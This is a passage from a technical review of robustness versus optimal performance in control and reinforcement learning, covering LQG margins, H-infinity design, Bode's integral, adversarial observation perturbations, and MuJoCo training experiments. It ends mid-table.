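Demanding tighter control makes the LQG controller more fragile, even though it makes the LQR more tolerant. When a motor's strength changes, the LQG controller's filter still predicts the effect of each command using the old strength, and high gains amplify the resulting error in the estimate. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the LQG controller regains the LQR's margins if the filter's model changes along with the plant. In practice, the model stays the same when a motor weakens, unless the machine can detect the fault.

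The controller in this example is optimal for random sensor noise, but if the sensor has a persistent, constant offset, $x_1$ settles at $df$ times that offset. With both gains at 10, a sensor that reads 1 millimetre high moves the plant 100 millimetres from its target.

The controller that performs better on the unperturbed plant can therefore perform worse on a perturbed one. In the task with $q=\sigma=60$, a more cautious controller with $f=d=5$ has an average cost of about 16,000 on the unperturbed plant, twice the optimal controller's 8,000. But it remains stable for $m$ up to 1.04, so if the motor is 2% too strong, its cost stays finite while the optimal controller's cost grows without bound.

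### From failed designs to H-infinity control

Engineers had run into the problem before Doyle's proof. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, write that attention shifted from optimality to robustness in 1975, after disappointing attempts to apply LQG theory to realistic problems. In one classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing. Safonov and Fan attribute both failures to neglect of stability margins.

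Lehtomaki and colleagues add that the Trident's depth-keeping control loop became unstable when one of its two actuators saturated. A saturated actuator is at its limit and doesn't respond to further commands, so its effective gain can fall below half the nominal value, the lowest at which even an LQR guarantees stability. For plants that are stable without control, they describe a different way of choosing the gains that keeps the loop stable under any gain reduction, down to zero. They also warn that LQG controllers with inadequate margins can "look quite reasonable in the time domain", and cite a published design whose phase margin of less than 10 degrees would not have shown up in an unperturbed test.

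One remedy is to keep the LQG method but design the filter as if extra noise entered the plant where the command does. As this assumed noise grows, the margins approach those of the LQR, provided the plant is minimum phase, which rules out plants that first move the wrong way. The noise has to enter there. In Doyle's example, the disturbance instead acts on both states, and raising its assumed intensity $\sigma$ shrinks the upper margin.

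H-infinity design changes the objective itself. LQG minimises an average over random noise, whereas H-infinity design minimises a peak. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, starts from the sensitivity function

$$S = \frac{1}{1+L},$$

whose size at each frequency is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance. The H-infinity norm of $S$ is its largest size at any frequency, so minimising it protects against the worst possible sine wave.

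The same kind of peak describes tolerance of model errors. Suppose the real loop gain may differ from the model by a fraction of up to $|W(j\omega)|$ at each frequency. With $T = L/(1+L)$, the loop stays stable under every such error exactly when

$$|W(j\omega)\,T(j\omega)| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency}.$$

In the standard form of the problem, the engineer sets a limit on the peak and finds all the controllers that keep the peak below that limit. *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* (Doyle, Glover and colleagues, 1989) gives comparatively simple formulas for finding them.

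Robustness alone is a poor objective. Kwakernaak points out that if the plant is stable and every possible error leaves it stable, a controller that does nothing is perfectly robust. Practical designs therefore penalise $S$ and $T$ together, weighting each at the frequencies where it matters.

This protection lowers performance in the clean task. LQG has the lowest average cost there by definition, so an H-infinity controller can at best equal it. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, wrote of the field's choice: "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything". Kwakernaak explains that a bound $W$ wide enough to cover variation in one physical parameter may also admit many errors that never occur, and guarding against them lowers performance needlessly.

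### Bode's integral

A law about feedback explains why performance in one respect so often costs robustness in another. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, state it for a stable closed loop whose loop gain has at least two more poles than zeros, which means that it falls off quickly at high frequencies. If the loop gain has no unstable poles, then

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = 0.$$

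Feedback suppresses disturbances at frequencies where $|S|$ is below 1 and its logarithm is therefore negative. Because the logarithm integrates to zero over all frequencies, $|S|$ must exceed 1 at other frequencies, where feedback amplifies disturbances. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies from 0 to 1 radian per second. This contributes an area of $-2.3$. If the amplification can spread evenly over the next 10 radians per second, disturbances there grow by only 26%. If the motors and sensors limit it to the next 2 radians per second, disturbances there grow by a factor of 3.2. Amplification also means small margins, because $|S|$ is one divided by the distance between $L$ and $-1$.

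The constraint is worse for unstable plants, because the integral then equals $\pi$ times the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles, which measure how fast the uncontrolled plant diverges. Doyle's plant has two such poles at 1, so the area of amplification must exceed the area of suppression by $2\pi$ under any stabilising linear controller.

This law does not apply to an ideal LQR loop, which has only one more pole than zeros, because Bode's condition requires at least two. Kalman's inequality means that $|S|$ never exceeds 1 in the ideal loop, so the LQR amplifies no disturbance at any frequency. Lehtomaki and colleagues note that physical systems always have at least two more poles than zeros. Delays and lags that the model omits therefore bring the real loop closer to $-1$ at some frequency than Kalman's inequality allows.

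Doyle later dismissed the guaranteed margins of LQR as "of no practical value". That seems too strong for a slow controller whose gain is already small at the frequencies where the model is wrong, but it fits an aggressive controller better. Lehtomaki and colleagues themselves warn that the guarantees are inadequate if excessive gains extend the loop's bandwidth into frequencies where its phase is unknown.

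The integral fixes the total for a given plant but allows many ways of distributing it, so better controllers aren't always less robust. A poor controller may suppress little at the frequencies that matter and still have a large peak elsewhere. Improving it can raise both its clean score and its margins. The trade-off becomes unavoidable only among controllers that already use the available frequencies well.

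### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's plant

Doyle's result also applies to reinforcement learning, even though it needs no equations for the plant. If the reward is the negative of the LQG cost, a successful training method will approach the LQG controller and its small margins.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) demonstrated this in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a version of Doyle's plant with 0.1-second time steps and strong penalties on error. Their controller had four adjustable parameters, and they took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs, so the experiment tests the objective without the noise of ordinary training.

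| | Cost | Stable gain range | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG controller | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.070° |
| Best trained controller | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.331° |

The trained controller came within about 8% of the optimal cost, and a gain error of just over 1% would still destabilise it.

To remedy this, they multiplied the motor command by $1+\delta$ during training, drawing $\delta$ at random between $-b$ and $b$. They tried values of $b$ from 0 to 0.4, with 20 training runs at each. Larger values of $b$ produced larger margins but worse performance on the unperturbed plant, so an engineer can use $b$ to choose how much unperturbed performance to give up. Adding more random disturbance $w$ doesn't have the same effect, because training with an outside disturbance doesn't favor controllers that tolerate a different motor strength. On Doyle's plant, it reduces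 the margins.

A second experiment used a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow motion of the whole body and a lightly damped vibration ten times as fast. Venkataraman and Seiler measured robustness by the disk margin, a number $m_d$ such that the loop stays stable under any combination of gain and phase change inside a disk that spans gains from $1/m_d$ to $m_d$. The optimal controller had a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091. In 25 training runs without perturbation, the best controllers had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but their disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. The highest margin guarantees stability under a gain increase of up to 31%, and the lowest only up to about 1%. Controllers with similar costs in the unperturbed task can therefore differ greatly in robustness, even with the same plant and training method.

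### The cost of learning a fragile controller from data

Doyle's example assumes that the engineer's model was exactly right before the motor changed. In practice, engineers estimate the model from data, and the estimation error acts like a small perturbation. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* how much this error must worsen the controller's performance.

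In their setting, a linear plant has an unknown parameter $\theta$, such as the strength of a motor. An exploratory controller runs the plant $N$ times and records the commands and sensor readings. A learning algorithm of any kind turns these records into a linear controller. The excess cost is the amount by which this controller's average cost exceeds that of the best controller for the true $\theta$. Lee and colleagues considered the worst case over a small neighbourhood of plants, which rules out an algorithm that ignores the data and happens to fit one plant. Once $N$ is large enough, the expected excess cost in that worst case is at least

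$$\frac{1}{4N}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(H\,\mathrm{FI}^{-1}\right).$$

The Fisher information $\mathrm{FI}$ measures how much each run reveals about $\theta$, and $H$ measures how quickly the cost rises when the controller is designed for a slightly wrong $\theta$. With a single unknown parameter, an error of $\varepsilon$ adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}H\varepsilon^2$ to the cost. The bound becomes $H/(4N\,\mathrm{FI})$, so fragile optimal controllers, which have a large $H$, need more data.

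They then worked out a discrete-time variant of Doyle's plant in which one number, here called $\rho$, sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on effort. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the optimal cost approaches a constant, but $H$ grows as $2048\,\rho^{-3/2}$ and the information per run stays roughly the same. Reducing $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore multiplies the data needed for a given excess cost by 1,000. Less sensor noise and a smaller penalty on effort make the problem harder because the optimal controller becomes so aggressive that its loop is almost unstable.

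A variant with a stable plant showed the same rate of growth. Measuring the full state slowed the growth to $\rho^{-1/2}$ but did not remove it. In that version the LQR's own upper gain margin also shrinks towards zero. This is possible because the universal guarantee of one half to infinity covers only controllers that act continuously, not digital controllers that act in discrete steps.

A more sophisticated algorithm cannot avoid the bound. Estimating $\theta$ and then designing the optimal controller for the estimate has an excess cost that approaches twice the bound as data accumulate, so another algorithm could then at most halve it. The bound also applies to a neural network given a longer history of observations, a common way to compensate for missing measurements. Better exploration can help because each run then provides more information. Designing for fictitious noise also makes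 the controller less sensitive, but it then no longer reaches the lowest cost when data are plentiful.

More data does not help if the model has the wrong form. Lee and colleagues describe an engineer who fixes one entry of the motor's model at a value off by $\varepsilon$. The excess cost is then proportional to $\varepsilon^2 H$ no matter how many runs the engineer records. A motor that weakens after training creates the same kind of mismatch.

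### What the proofs leave open

Doyle's plant proves that a controller with the best possible unperturbed score can have almost no tolerance of a motor fault, which refutes any claim that robustness always tracks performance. Venkataraman and Seiler's experiment shows that training can find such a controller. Neither result shows how often this happens. Doyle chose his plant to make the point, and Lee and colleagues call their variant of it contrived, though they expect similar sensitivity in systems that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Lehtomaki and colleagues also mention the opposite case, in which an LQG loop has better margins than the same design with full state measurement.

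The theorems also concern linear plants and controllers at or near the optimum. A neural network that controls a legged robot is nonlinear, and its training may stop far from the best possible score, where clean performance and robustness can still improve together. Theory about optimal robust policies in decision processes does not assume linearity, but it also describes optima. Estimating how often trained controllers are fragile requires training many of them and perturbing each one.

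## Theory from reinforcement learning: whether the best policy can also be the most robust

Reinforcement-learning theory describes a task as a Markov decision process, with states, actions, rewards and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This probability depends only on the current state and action. For the delivery robot, a state could be the positions and speeds of its body and joints, and an action could be a set of motor torques.

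The value of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$, written $V^\pi(s)$, is the discounted reward it can expect to collect from there. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected reward that any policy can collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

In every state, a Bellman-optimal policy takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) calls such a policy uniformly optimal because no other policy has a higher value from any starting state.

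### When the policy observes the wrong state

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) added a worst-case adversary to this model. In its state-adversarial Markov decision process, the adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from an allowed set $B(s)$. The set might contain every reading within a sensor's error range. The policy chooses its action based on the false state, but the machine's next state depends on the true one. The adversary knows the policy in advance. From every state, an optimal robust policy does at least as well against its worst adversary as any other policy does against its own.

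Such a policy may not exist. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a three-state example, but two states are enough. Suppose a robot moves between two stations, left and right. At each step it can stay or switch, and it earns one point if it ends the step at the right station. With $\gamma = 0.99$, earning a point at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The adversary can make either station look like the other.

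| Policy | No perturbation, from left / right | Worst perturbation, from left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at left, stay at right | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Always stay | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Always switch | 50.3 / 49.7 | 50.3 / 49.7 |
| Flip a coin | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

The first policy is Bellman-optimal, but the adversary can make it take the wrong action every time. To be sure of 100 points from the right station, a policy must stay there whatever it observes. Such a policy also stays at the left station and earns nothing, although switching would have earned about 50. So no policy is best from both stations. Under the worst perturbation, any policy's values from the two stations add up to at most 100, so a policy that reaches this total can only improve its value from one station by lowering its value from the other.

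The result depends on the condition "from every state". If the company knows that the robot always starts at the right station, always staying is the best choice. The result also concerns policies that react only to the current observation. If the robot could read its own score, it could determine its location after one step, and a wrong first action would lose only one point in 100.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much a policy can lose:

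$$\max_s\left[V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\right] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid \hat{s})\right).$$

Here $V^{\pi\circ\nu^*}$ is the policy's value against its worst adversary. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities the policy gives to any set of actions in the two states. The constant $\alpha$ is $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward, which is about 19,800 for the two stations. Since no policy there can lose more than 100 points, the bound is informative only if the probabilities differ by less than about half a percentage point.

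The bound still gives a reason to penalise policies whose actions change sharply between neighbouring states, and Zhang and colleagues add such a penalty to training. Too strong a penalty would favour policies that ignore their sensors, like the coin flip. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) addresses this by putting reward first and letting the policy give up only a limited amount of it for robustness to noisy observations.

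### The case in which the best policy is also the most robust

The two-station example needs an adversary that can confuse states in which different actions are best. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, assume that this never happens. Under their consistency assumption, every state in $B(s)$ has the same optimal action as $s$ itself. They then prove that an optimal robust policy exists and that it is the Bellman-optimal policy. Their proof uses a modified Bellman equation, but a shorter argument gives the same conclusion:

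1. The Bellman-optimal policy takes the best action for whatever state it observes.
2. By assumption, the best action for the false state is also the best action for the true one.
3. The policy therefore still acts optimally under any allowed perturbation, and its value stays at the unperturbed optimum.
4. No other policy can have a higher value under its worst perturbation, because the adversary can always leave the observations alone, and without perturbation no policy beats the optimum.

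The optimal policy's drop is then zero, so even the strong claim that better controllers lose less holds, at least when comparing the optimal policy with any other. But the assumption already contains most of this conclusion, so the result is useful only to the extent that the assumption is realistic.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, build the assumption into an "intrinsic" version of the decision process, where the adversary may only make errors that leave the optimal action unchanged. They argue that in complex tasks this version hardly differs from the original, because errors can change the optimal action only near states where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps. For errors of size up to $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, they estimate that these exceptional states occupy a volume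 of roughly $\varepsilon^d$, which is tiny.

That estimate seems too optimistic. It holds if ties occur only at isolated points. But if steering left is best in one region and steering right is best in the next, and $Q^*$ is continuous, the ties form a surface between the regions. The volume within $\varepsilon$ of a surface shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If one flat surface cuts across the middle of a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, errors of up to 0.01 affect about 2% of the states, whereas $\varepsilon^d$ is $10^{-20}$.

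Volume can also be a poor guide to how often a controller meets these states. A controller that balances a pole by pushing left or right changes its action when the pole is nearly upright, and a good controller keeps the pole there most of the time.

Mistakes near a tie are individually cheap, though, because the two actions have almost the same value. If $Q^*$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between states, a wrong action caused by an error of size $\varepsilon$ costs at most $2K\varepsilon$. Over a whole run, the optimal policy then loses at most

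$$\frac{2K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This weaker guarantee also applies to continuous actions such as torques, which Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. It doesn't need the consistency assumption, which usually fails for torques because a slightly different knee angle requires a slightly different torque. For a machine that is hard to stabilise, $K$ may be so large that the guarantee is of little use.

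### Which faults satisfy the assumption

Whether a sensor error is harmless depends on where the machine is. If the delivery robot only has to choose between going straight and turning, a 5-centimetre position error doesn't matter in the middle of a wide pavement but can make it choose wrongly at the kerb. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that relies on an inaccurate satellite position and drives into a wall. A dead sensor that always reads zero is worse, since it makes very different states look alike.

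The theorem does not cover a weakened motor or a heavier load. The policy still observes the true state, but the transition probabilities $P$ change, and so does $Q^*$. Zhang and colleagues point to a different model for such changes, the robust Markov decision process, in which the adversary chooses $P$ from a set of possibilities.

An example from Grand-Clément shows how the best action can change. From a starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one. Action 2 reverses these probabilities. The good state gives one point, and both states lead back to the start. If $p$ is 0.9 in training, the optimal policy always takes action 1 and reaches the good state 90% of the time. If a fault lowers $p$ to 0.1, the same policy reaches it only 10% of the time. A policy that picks each action with equal probability reaches it 50% of the time in both cases,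 which is the best possible guarantee if $p$ could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

A robust policy exists here, but it isn't the Bellman-optimal one. Grand-Clément's notes show that robust processes have policies that are best from every state if the set of possibilities is "rectangular", meaning that the adversary can choose the transitions in each state independently. A weak knee doesn't fit this description well, because it is equally weak in every state. A policy planned for a rectangular set may therefore guard against combinations of transitions that no single fault could produce, as can an H-infinity controller designed with a wide error bound.

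Some changes in the dynamics don't change which actions are best. A heavier robot may need more energy for every route while the shortest route remains the best. The Bellman-optimal policy then still has the highest perturbed score, but it may score less than before because the best achievable score may be lower for the heavier robot. Unlike the theorem about sensor errors, this gives no reason to expect better policies to lose fewer points.

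### Why nearly optimal policies can still be fragile

Ordinary training aims for the Bellman-optimal policy, yet small sensor errors can ruin the policies it produces. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. Deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate $Q^*$, reduces the average error over the states it visits. Li and colleagues construct a task in which an estimate can have an arbitrarily small average error and give the wrong action in only a tiny share of states, while every state lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of those states.

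Suppose the states are the points on a line from 0 to 1, and sensor errors can reach 0.01. A trained policy takes the wrong action on 50 short intervals, each 0.0001 long and spaced 0.02 apart. The intervals cover only 0.5% of the line, so a test without sensor errors would barely reveal them. But from any point, an adversary can shift the observation into one of them.

Random errors are far less dangerous here, because a small one would land in a bad interval only about 0.5% of the time, hardly more often than with no error.

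Such intervals can't occur all over the line if the largest error in the estimate is small, not just the average. In the same task, the states that an adversary can exploit then cover a length of only about $2\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues therefore train on an approximation of the largest error. The theorem establishes that a low average error doesn't rule out the bad intervals, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

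Training can also stop before it reaches the best policy. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, find that standard and adversarial training can reach different policies even when the same policy is best for both. They use this to explain the measured gap between the two methods.

### Safety limits leave no margin

Safety-constrained tasks have a separate source of conflict. The policy collects rewards but also incurs costs, for example when a robot exceeds a speed limit. The designer wants the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a limit $\kappa$. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a task "tempting" if some policy could earn more reward than the best safe policy by exceeding $\kappa$.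 The paper proves that in such a task, the best safe policy's expected cost is exactly $\kappa$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the cost limit is 10, and the supposedly optimal policy has a cost of 6 and a reward of 100. A tempting policy has a cost of 26 and a reward of 150. At the start of each run, the robot could choose the tempting policy with probability 0.2 and the supposedly optimal one otherwise. The expected cost would be $0.2 \times 26 + 0.8 \times 6 = 10$, which the limit allows, and the expected reward would be 110, so the supposedly optimal policy wasn't optimal. The same argument works whenever that policy's cost is below the limit.

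An optimal policy in a tempting task thus has no safety margin, and any sensor error that raises its expected cost puts it over the limit. For example, a robot that gets more reward for going faster will drive at the speed limit, so a speed sensor that reads 2% low will make it speed. An error that slows the robot down keeps it within the limit.

The result holds only if the limit lowers the highest reward a policy can earn, and if the policy can either mix strategies as in the proof or adjust its behaviour smoothly enough to reach the limit exactly. The limit applies to the average over runs, so individual runs may exceed it even without a sensor error. The result doesn't determine how far an error will push the policy over the limit, but Liu and colleagues prove separately that the excess is small if the errors are small and the policy's actions change slowly from state to state.

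In their experiments, the excess was large. One task rewarded a simulated car for driving fast between two boundaries and recorded a cost when it crossed them or sped. Without sensor errors, the standard policy earned a reward of 561 per run at a cost of 0.16. An adversary then shifted each sensor reading by up to 0.05 to maximise the car's *reward*. The cost rose to 184, but the reward also rose, to 625, so the car would seem to have improved if robustness were measured by reward alone. The attack works because any policy that earns more than the best safe policy breaks the cost limit by definition.

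Training against an adversary made the policies more robust but lowered their unperturbed reward. When the adversary used in training maximised cost, the car's cost under the reward-maximising attack fell to 0.02, but its unperturbed reward was 10% lower than the standard policy's. In a second task, where the car had to circle inside a safe region, the same training cut the cost under attack from 89 to 9 and lowered the unperturbed reward by 40%.

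### Maximum-entropy training

Randomness gave the best guarantee in Grand-Clément's example, and a widely used family of training methods deliberately keeps some of it. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises

$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\right)\right],$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy's choice is and $\alpha$ here sets how much that randomness counts. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that with $\alpha=1$ this objective gives a lower bound on a worst-case reward:

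$$\min_{\tilde p,\,\tilde r}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\right] \ge \exp\!\left(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi; p, \bar r) + \log T\right).$$

On the left, an adversary changes the dynamics from $p$ to $\tilde p$ and the reward from $r$ to $\tilde r$, within limits. The right side is the maximum-entropy objective under the original dynamics, but with a more pessimistic reward,

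$$\bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t].$$

The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily and requires the original reward $r$ to be positive. The second term favours states where the outcome is already uncertain. A designer who wants the guarantee for $r$ has to train on $\bar r$, which can be hard to calculate when the randomness of the dynamics varies from state to state. Training on $r$ itself gives a guarantee for a different reward.

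The adversary can make a few large changes to the dynamics or many small ones, within a total budget. Making likely transitions unlikely uses more of the budget. With a finite set of actions, the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the run, so the guarantee covers larger changes when the policy is more random. If the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise, the allowed changes include limited shifts in the expected next state, such as those caused by a slightly weak motor. The theorem doesn't cover errors in the observations.

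Intuitively, a policy that acts partly at random practises recovering from its own disturbances and learns several ways to do the task. Eysenbach (2021), in a blog post about the paper, describes a simulated robot that had to insert a peg into a hole. When an adversary moved the hole by up to 1 centimetre, policies from standard and maximum-entropy training always succeeded. With shifts of up to 2 centimetres, the standard policy almost never succeeded, while the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95% of trials. In another experiment, a robot pushed a puck to a goal. Policies trained with different values of $\alpha$ all did well without disturbance, but only the one with the largest $\alpha$ coped when Eysenbach and Levine knocked the puck far off course.

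Adding noise to a policy after training isn't equivalent to maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy policy moved precisely near penalized areas and more randomly elsewhere, and it often got around a new obstacle. A standard policy with added noise could also get around the obstacle, but only by entering the penalized areas.

More randomness can also be harmful. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, describe a task where a robot first chooses between a good and a bad state. In the good state, it earns 1 point if its next action, a number between −1 and 1, lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 point whatever it does. With $\alpha=1$, the good state is worth about $1+\ln 0.2 = -0.6$, because the policy must be precise there, and the bad state is worth about $-1+\ln 2 = -0.3$.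 Maximum-entropy training therefore favors the bad state. A similar effect may explain why a maximum-entropy method failed to fly a simulated quadrotor with realistic dynamics while a standard method succeeded.

Too much entropy can also reduce robustness. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests on two chaotic systems with noisy observations. In one system, robustness kept improving as the entropy weight rose, but in the other it improved only up to a point and then declined.

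### When theory predicts alignment and when it predicts conflict

For an optimal policy without a safety limit, the prediction depends on whether the actions it takes under the perturbation are still the best available. The table applies this test to the delivery robot and also covers a policy with a safety limit.

| Situation | Prediction for the policy with the best unperturbed score |
|---|---|
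| Small position error on a wide pavement | It loses nothing and remains the best |
| Position error at the kerb | It may take the wrong action, and a more cautious policy may do better |
| Extra load that leaves the best actions unchanged | It may lose points but remains the best |
| Weak knee that calls for different torques | Some other policy does better |
| Speed sensor that reads low, with a binding speed limit | It breaks the limit |

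An engineer can check some of these cases before any robustness test by asking whether the fault would change what a well-informed operator should do. If so, the unperturbed score is a poor guide to robustness unless the policy can detect the fault and adapt. Otherwise, the optimal policy is safe to prefer, but a trained policy that only scores close to the optimum may still have the hidden weaknesses that Li and colleagues describe.

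## Training experiments on simulated controllers

In theory, ordinary and adversarial training can share a best policy. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Li and colleagues tested whether both find it in practice. They used four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robot-learning research: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. All earn reward mainly by moving forward.

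Both kinds of training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small changes to the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The policy saw the true observations in standard training, while in adversarial training it saw observations that an adversary had altered to minimise the policy's reward. Li and colleagues trained 17 controllers with each method and reported the median result.

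They then tested the controllers on clean observations, with random noise, and under five attacks that look for damaging errors. For each robot, the noise and the attacks had the same size limit.

| Robot | Training | Unperturbed return | Random noise | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Standard | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 |
| Hopper | Adversarial | 2,101 | 2,058 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | Standard | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 |
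| Walker2d | Adversarial | 2,095 | 1,815 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | Standard | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial | 1,412 | 1,363 | 1,079 |
| Ant | Standard | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 |
| Ant | Adversarial | 1,709 | 2,026 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training lowered the unperturbed return by between 32% (Hopper) and 72% (HalfCheetah). Under the worst attack, the adversarially trained policy outperformed the standard policy for all four robots. Under random noise, the standard policy's return was still at least 1.4 times as high for every robot.

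The reversal therefore depends on how harmful the errors are, even when their maximum size is the same. The attack needed to cause it also differs between robots. On Hopper, the standard policy already fell behind, by 2,035 to 3,156, under an attack guided by the estimated value of each action. On Walker2d, the standard policy still led by 4,507 to 1,944 under an attack that changes its actions as much as possible. It fell behind only under the three attacks that first train a model or an adversary against it.

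HalfCheetah also shows why retention alone is a poor guide. Under random noise, the adversarially trained policy kept 97% of its return and the standard policy 88%, but the standard policy still earned more than three times as much. The standard policy is therefore the better choice for ordinary sensor noise. The experiment doesn't settle which policy is better for a sensor with a constant offset, because such an offset is neither random nor chosen to do the most damage.

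### Why adversarial training lost so much reward

Li and colleagues argue that a strong adversary makes good policies harder to find. Training changes a policy in small steps and stops when no small step increases the return. In adversarial training, the return is measured under the worst attack, so fragile policies have low returns. A training run that reaches a mediocre robust policy may then be unable to reach a better one, because it would have to pass through the fragile policies between them.

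Training can get trapped at a policy that is robust but has a low return. In a demonstration task with two states and two actions, this happened from about a third of the starting policies. Nobody can work out where training would end from every starting policy of a large neural network, so the small task makes such traps only a plausible explanation for the walking robots' results.

Changing the adversary provides better evidence. Li and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, trains against the observation error that most changes the policy's action probabilities, instead of the one that most reduces its return. This change alone raised the unperturbed return by 75% on Hopper, 104% on Walker2d, 156% on HalfCheetah and 113% on Ant. The return under the worst attack also rose, by 4%, 173%, 209% and 61% in the same order. If robustness had required losing this reward, recovering it should have made the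 policies less robust.

The full version of BARPO also includes the ordinary training objective. The next table compares it with standard PPO and SA-PPO, a 2020 method that penalises policies whose actions change sharply between similar observations. Each cell gives the unperturbed return, then the return under the worst attack.

| Robot | Standard PPO | SA-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
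| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO closes most of the gap to standard PPO in unperturbed return. Its return is higher on Hopper and Walker2d, 4% lower on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant. SA-PPO also comes close to standard PPO or beats it, so a large loss of unperturbed return was never typical of robust training. BARPO's advantage on Hopper may partly reflect a weak baseline, because three other robust methods also beat standard PPO there.

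On HalfCheetah, adding the ordinary objective to the original adversarial training raised the unperturbed return from 1,412 to 4,997 and left the return under the worst attack almost unchanged, at about 1,090. The original method had therefore lost more than 70% of the achievable unperturbed return on that robot without any gain in robustness.

BARPO's policies still lose between 34% (HalfCheetah) and 64% (Hopper) of their return under the worst attack, although the theorem that both objectives share an optimum predicts no loss. Either training ends far from that optimum, or the attacks change which torques are best, which violates the theorem's assumption. The second explanation seems likely to be at least partly right, since that assumption usually fails for torques.

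### Training on weak motors, stiff joints and high friction

Many faults change the machine itself instead of its observations. Jayasinghe and colleagues compared several ways of preparing for such faults. They started with soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy training method. They trained one policy on a healthy robot and froze it.

A second policy, Robust SAC, trained with random faults. In each episode, the robot had no fault with probability 0.2. Otherwise it had one of five faults: weak motors, delayed commands, a heavier body, more damping in the joints, or altered ground friction. The severities covered the same ranges as in the later tests, and the policy received no information about which fault was present.

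A third policy was also trained with faults, and it received the type and severity of each fault as input. That information is not available when the controller is in use, so a separate network estimated it from recent observations and actions.

The last method, Jayasinghe and colleagues' own proposal, keeps the policy frozen and adds a small correction to its commands. Before deployment, they record how the joints move on a healthy robot. During deployment, the program compares the actual movement with the recording and learns the correction from the difference. It limits the size of the correction and phases it out when the robot is performing normally.

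| Robot | Fault | Frozen SAC | Robust SAC | SAC with fault estimate | Frozen SAC with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Weak motors | 3,612 | 3,093 | 7,548 | 7,239 |
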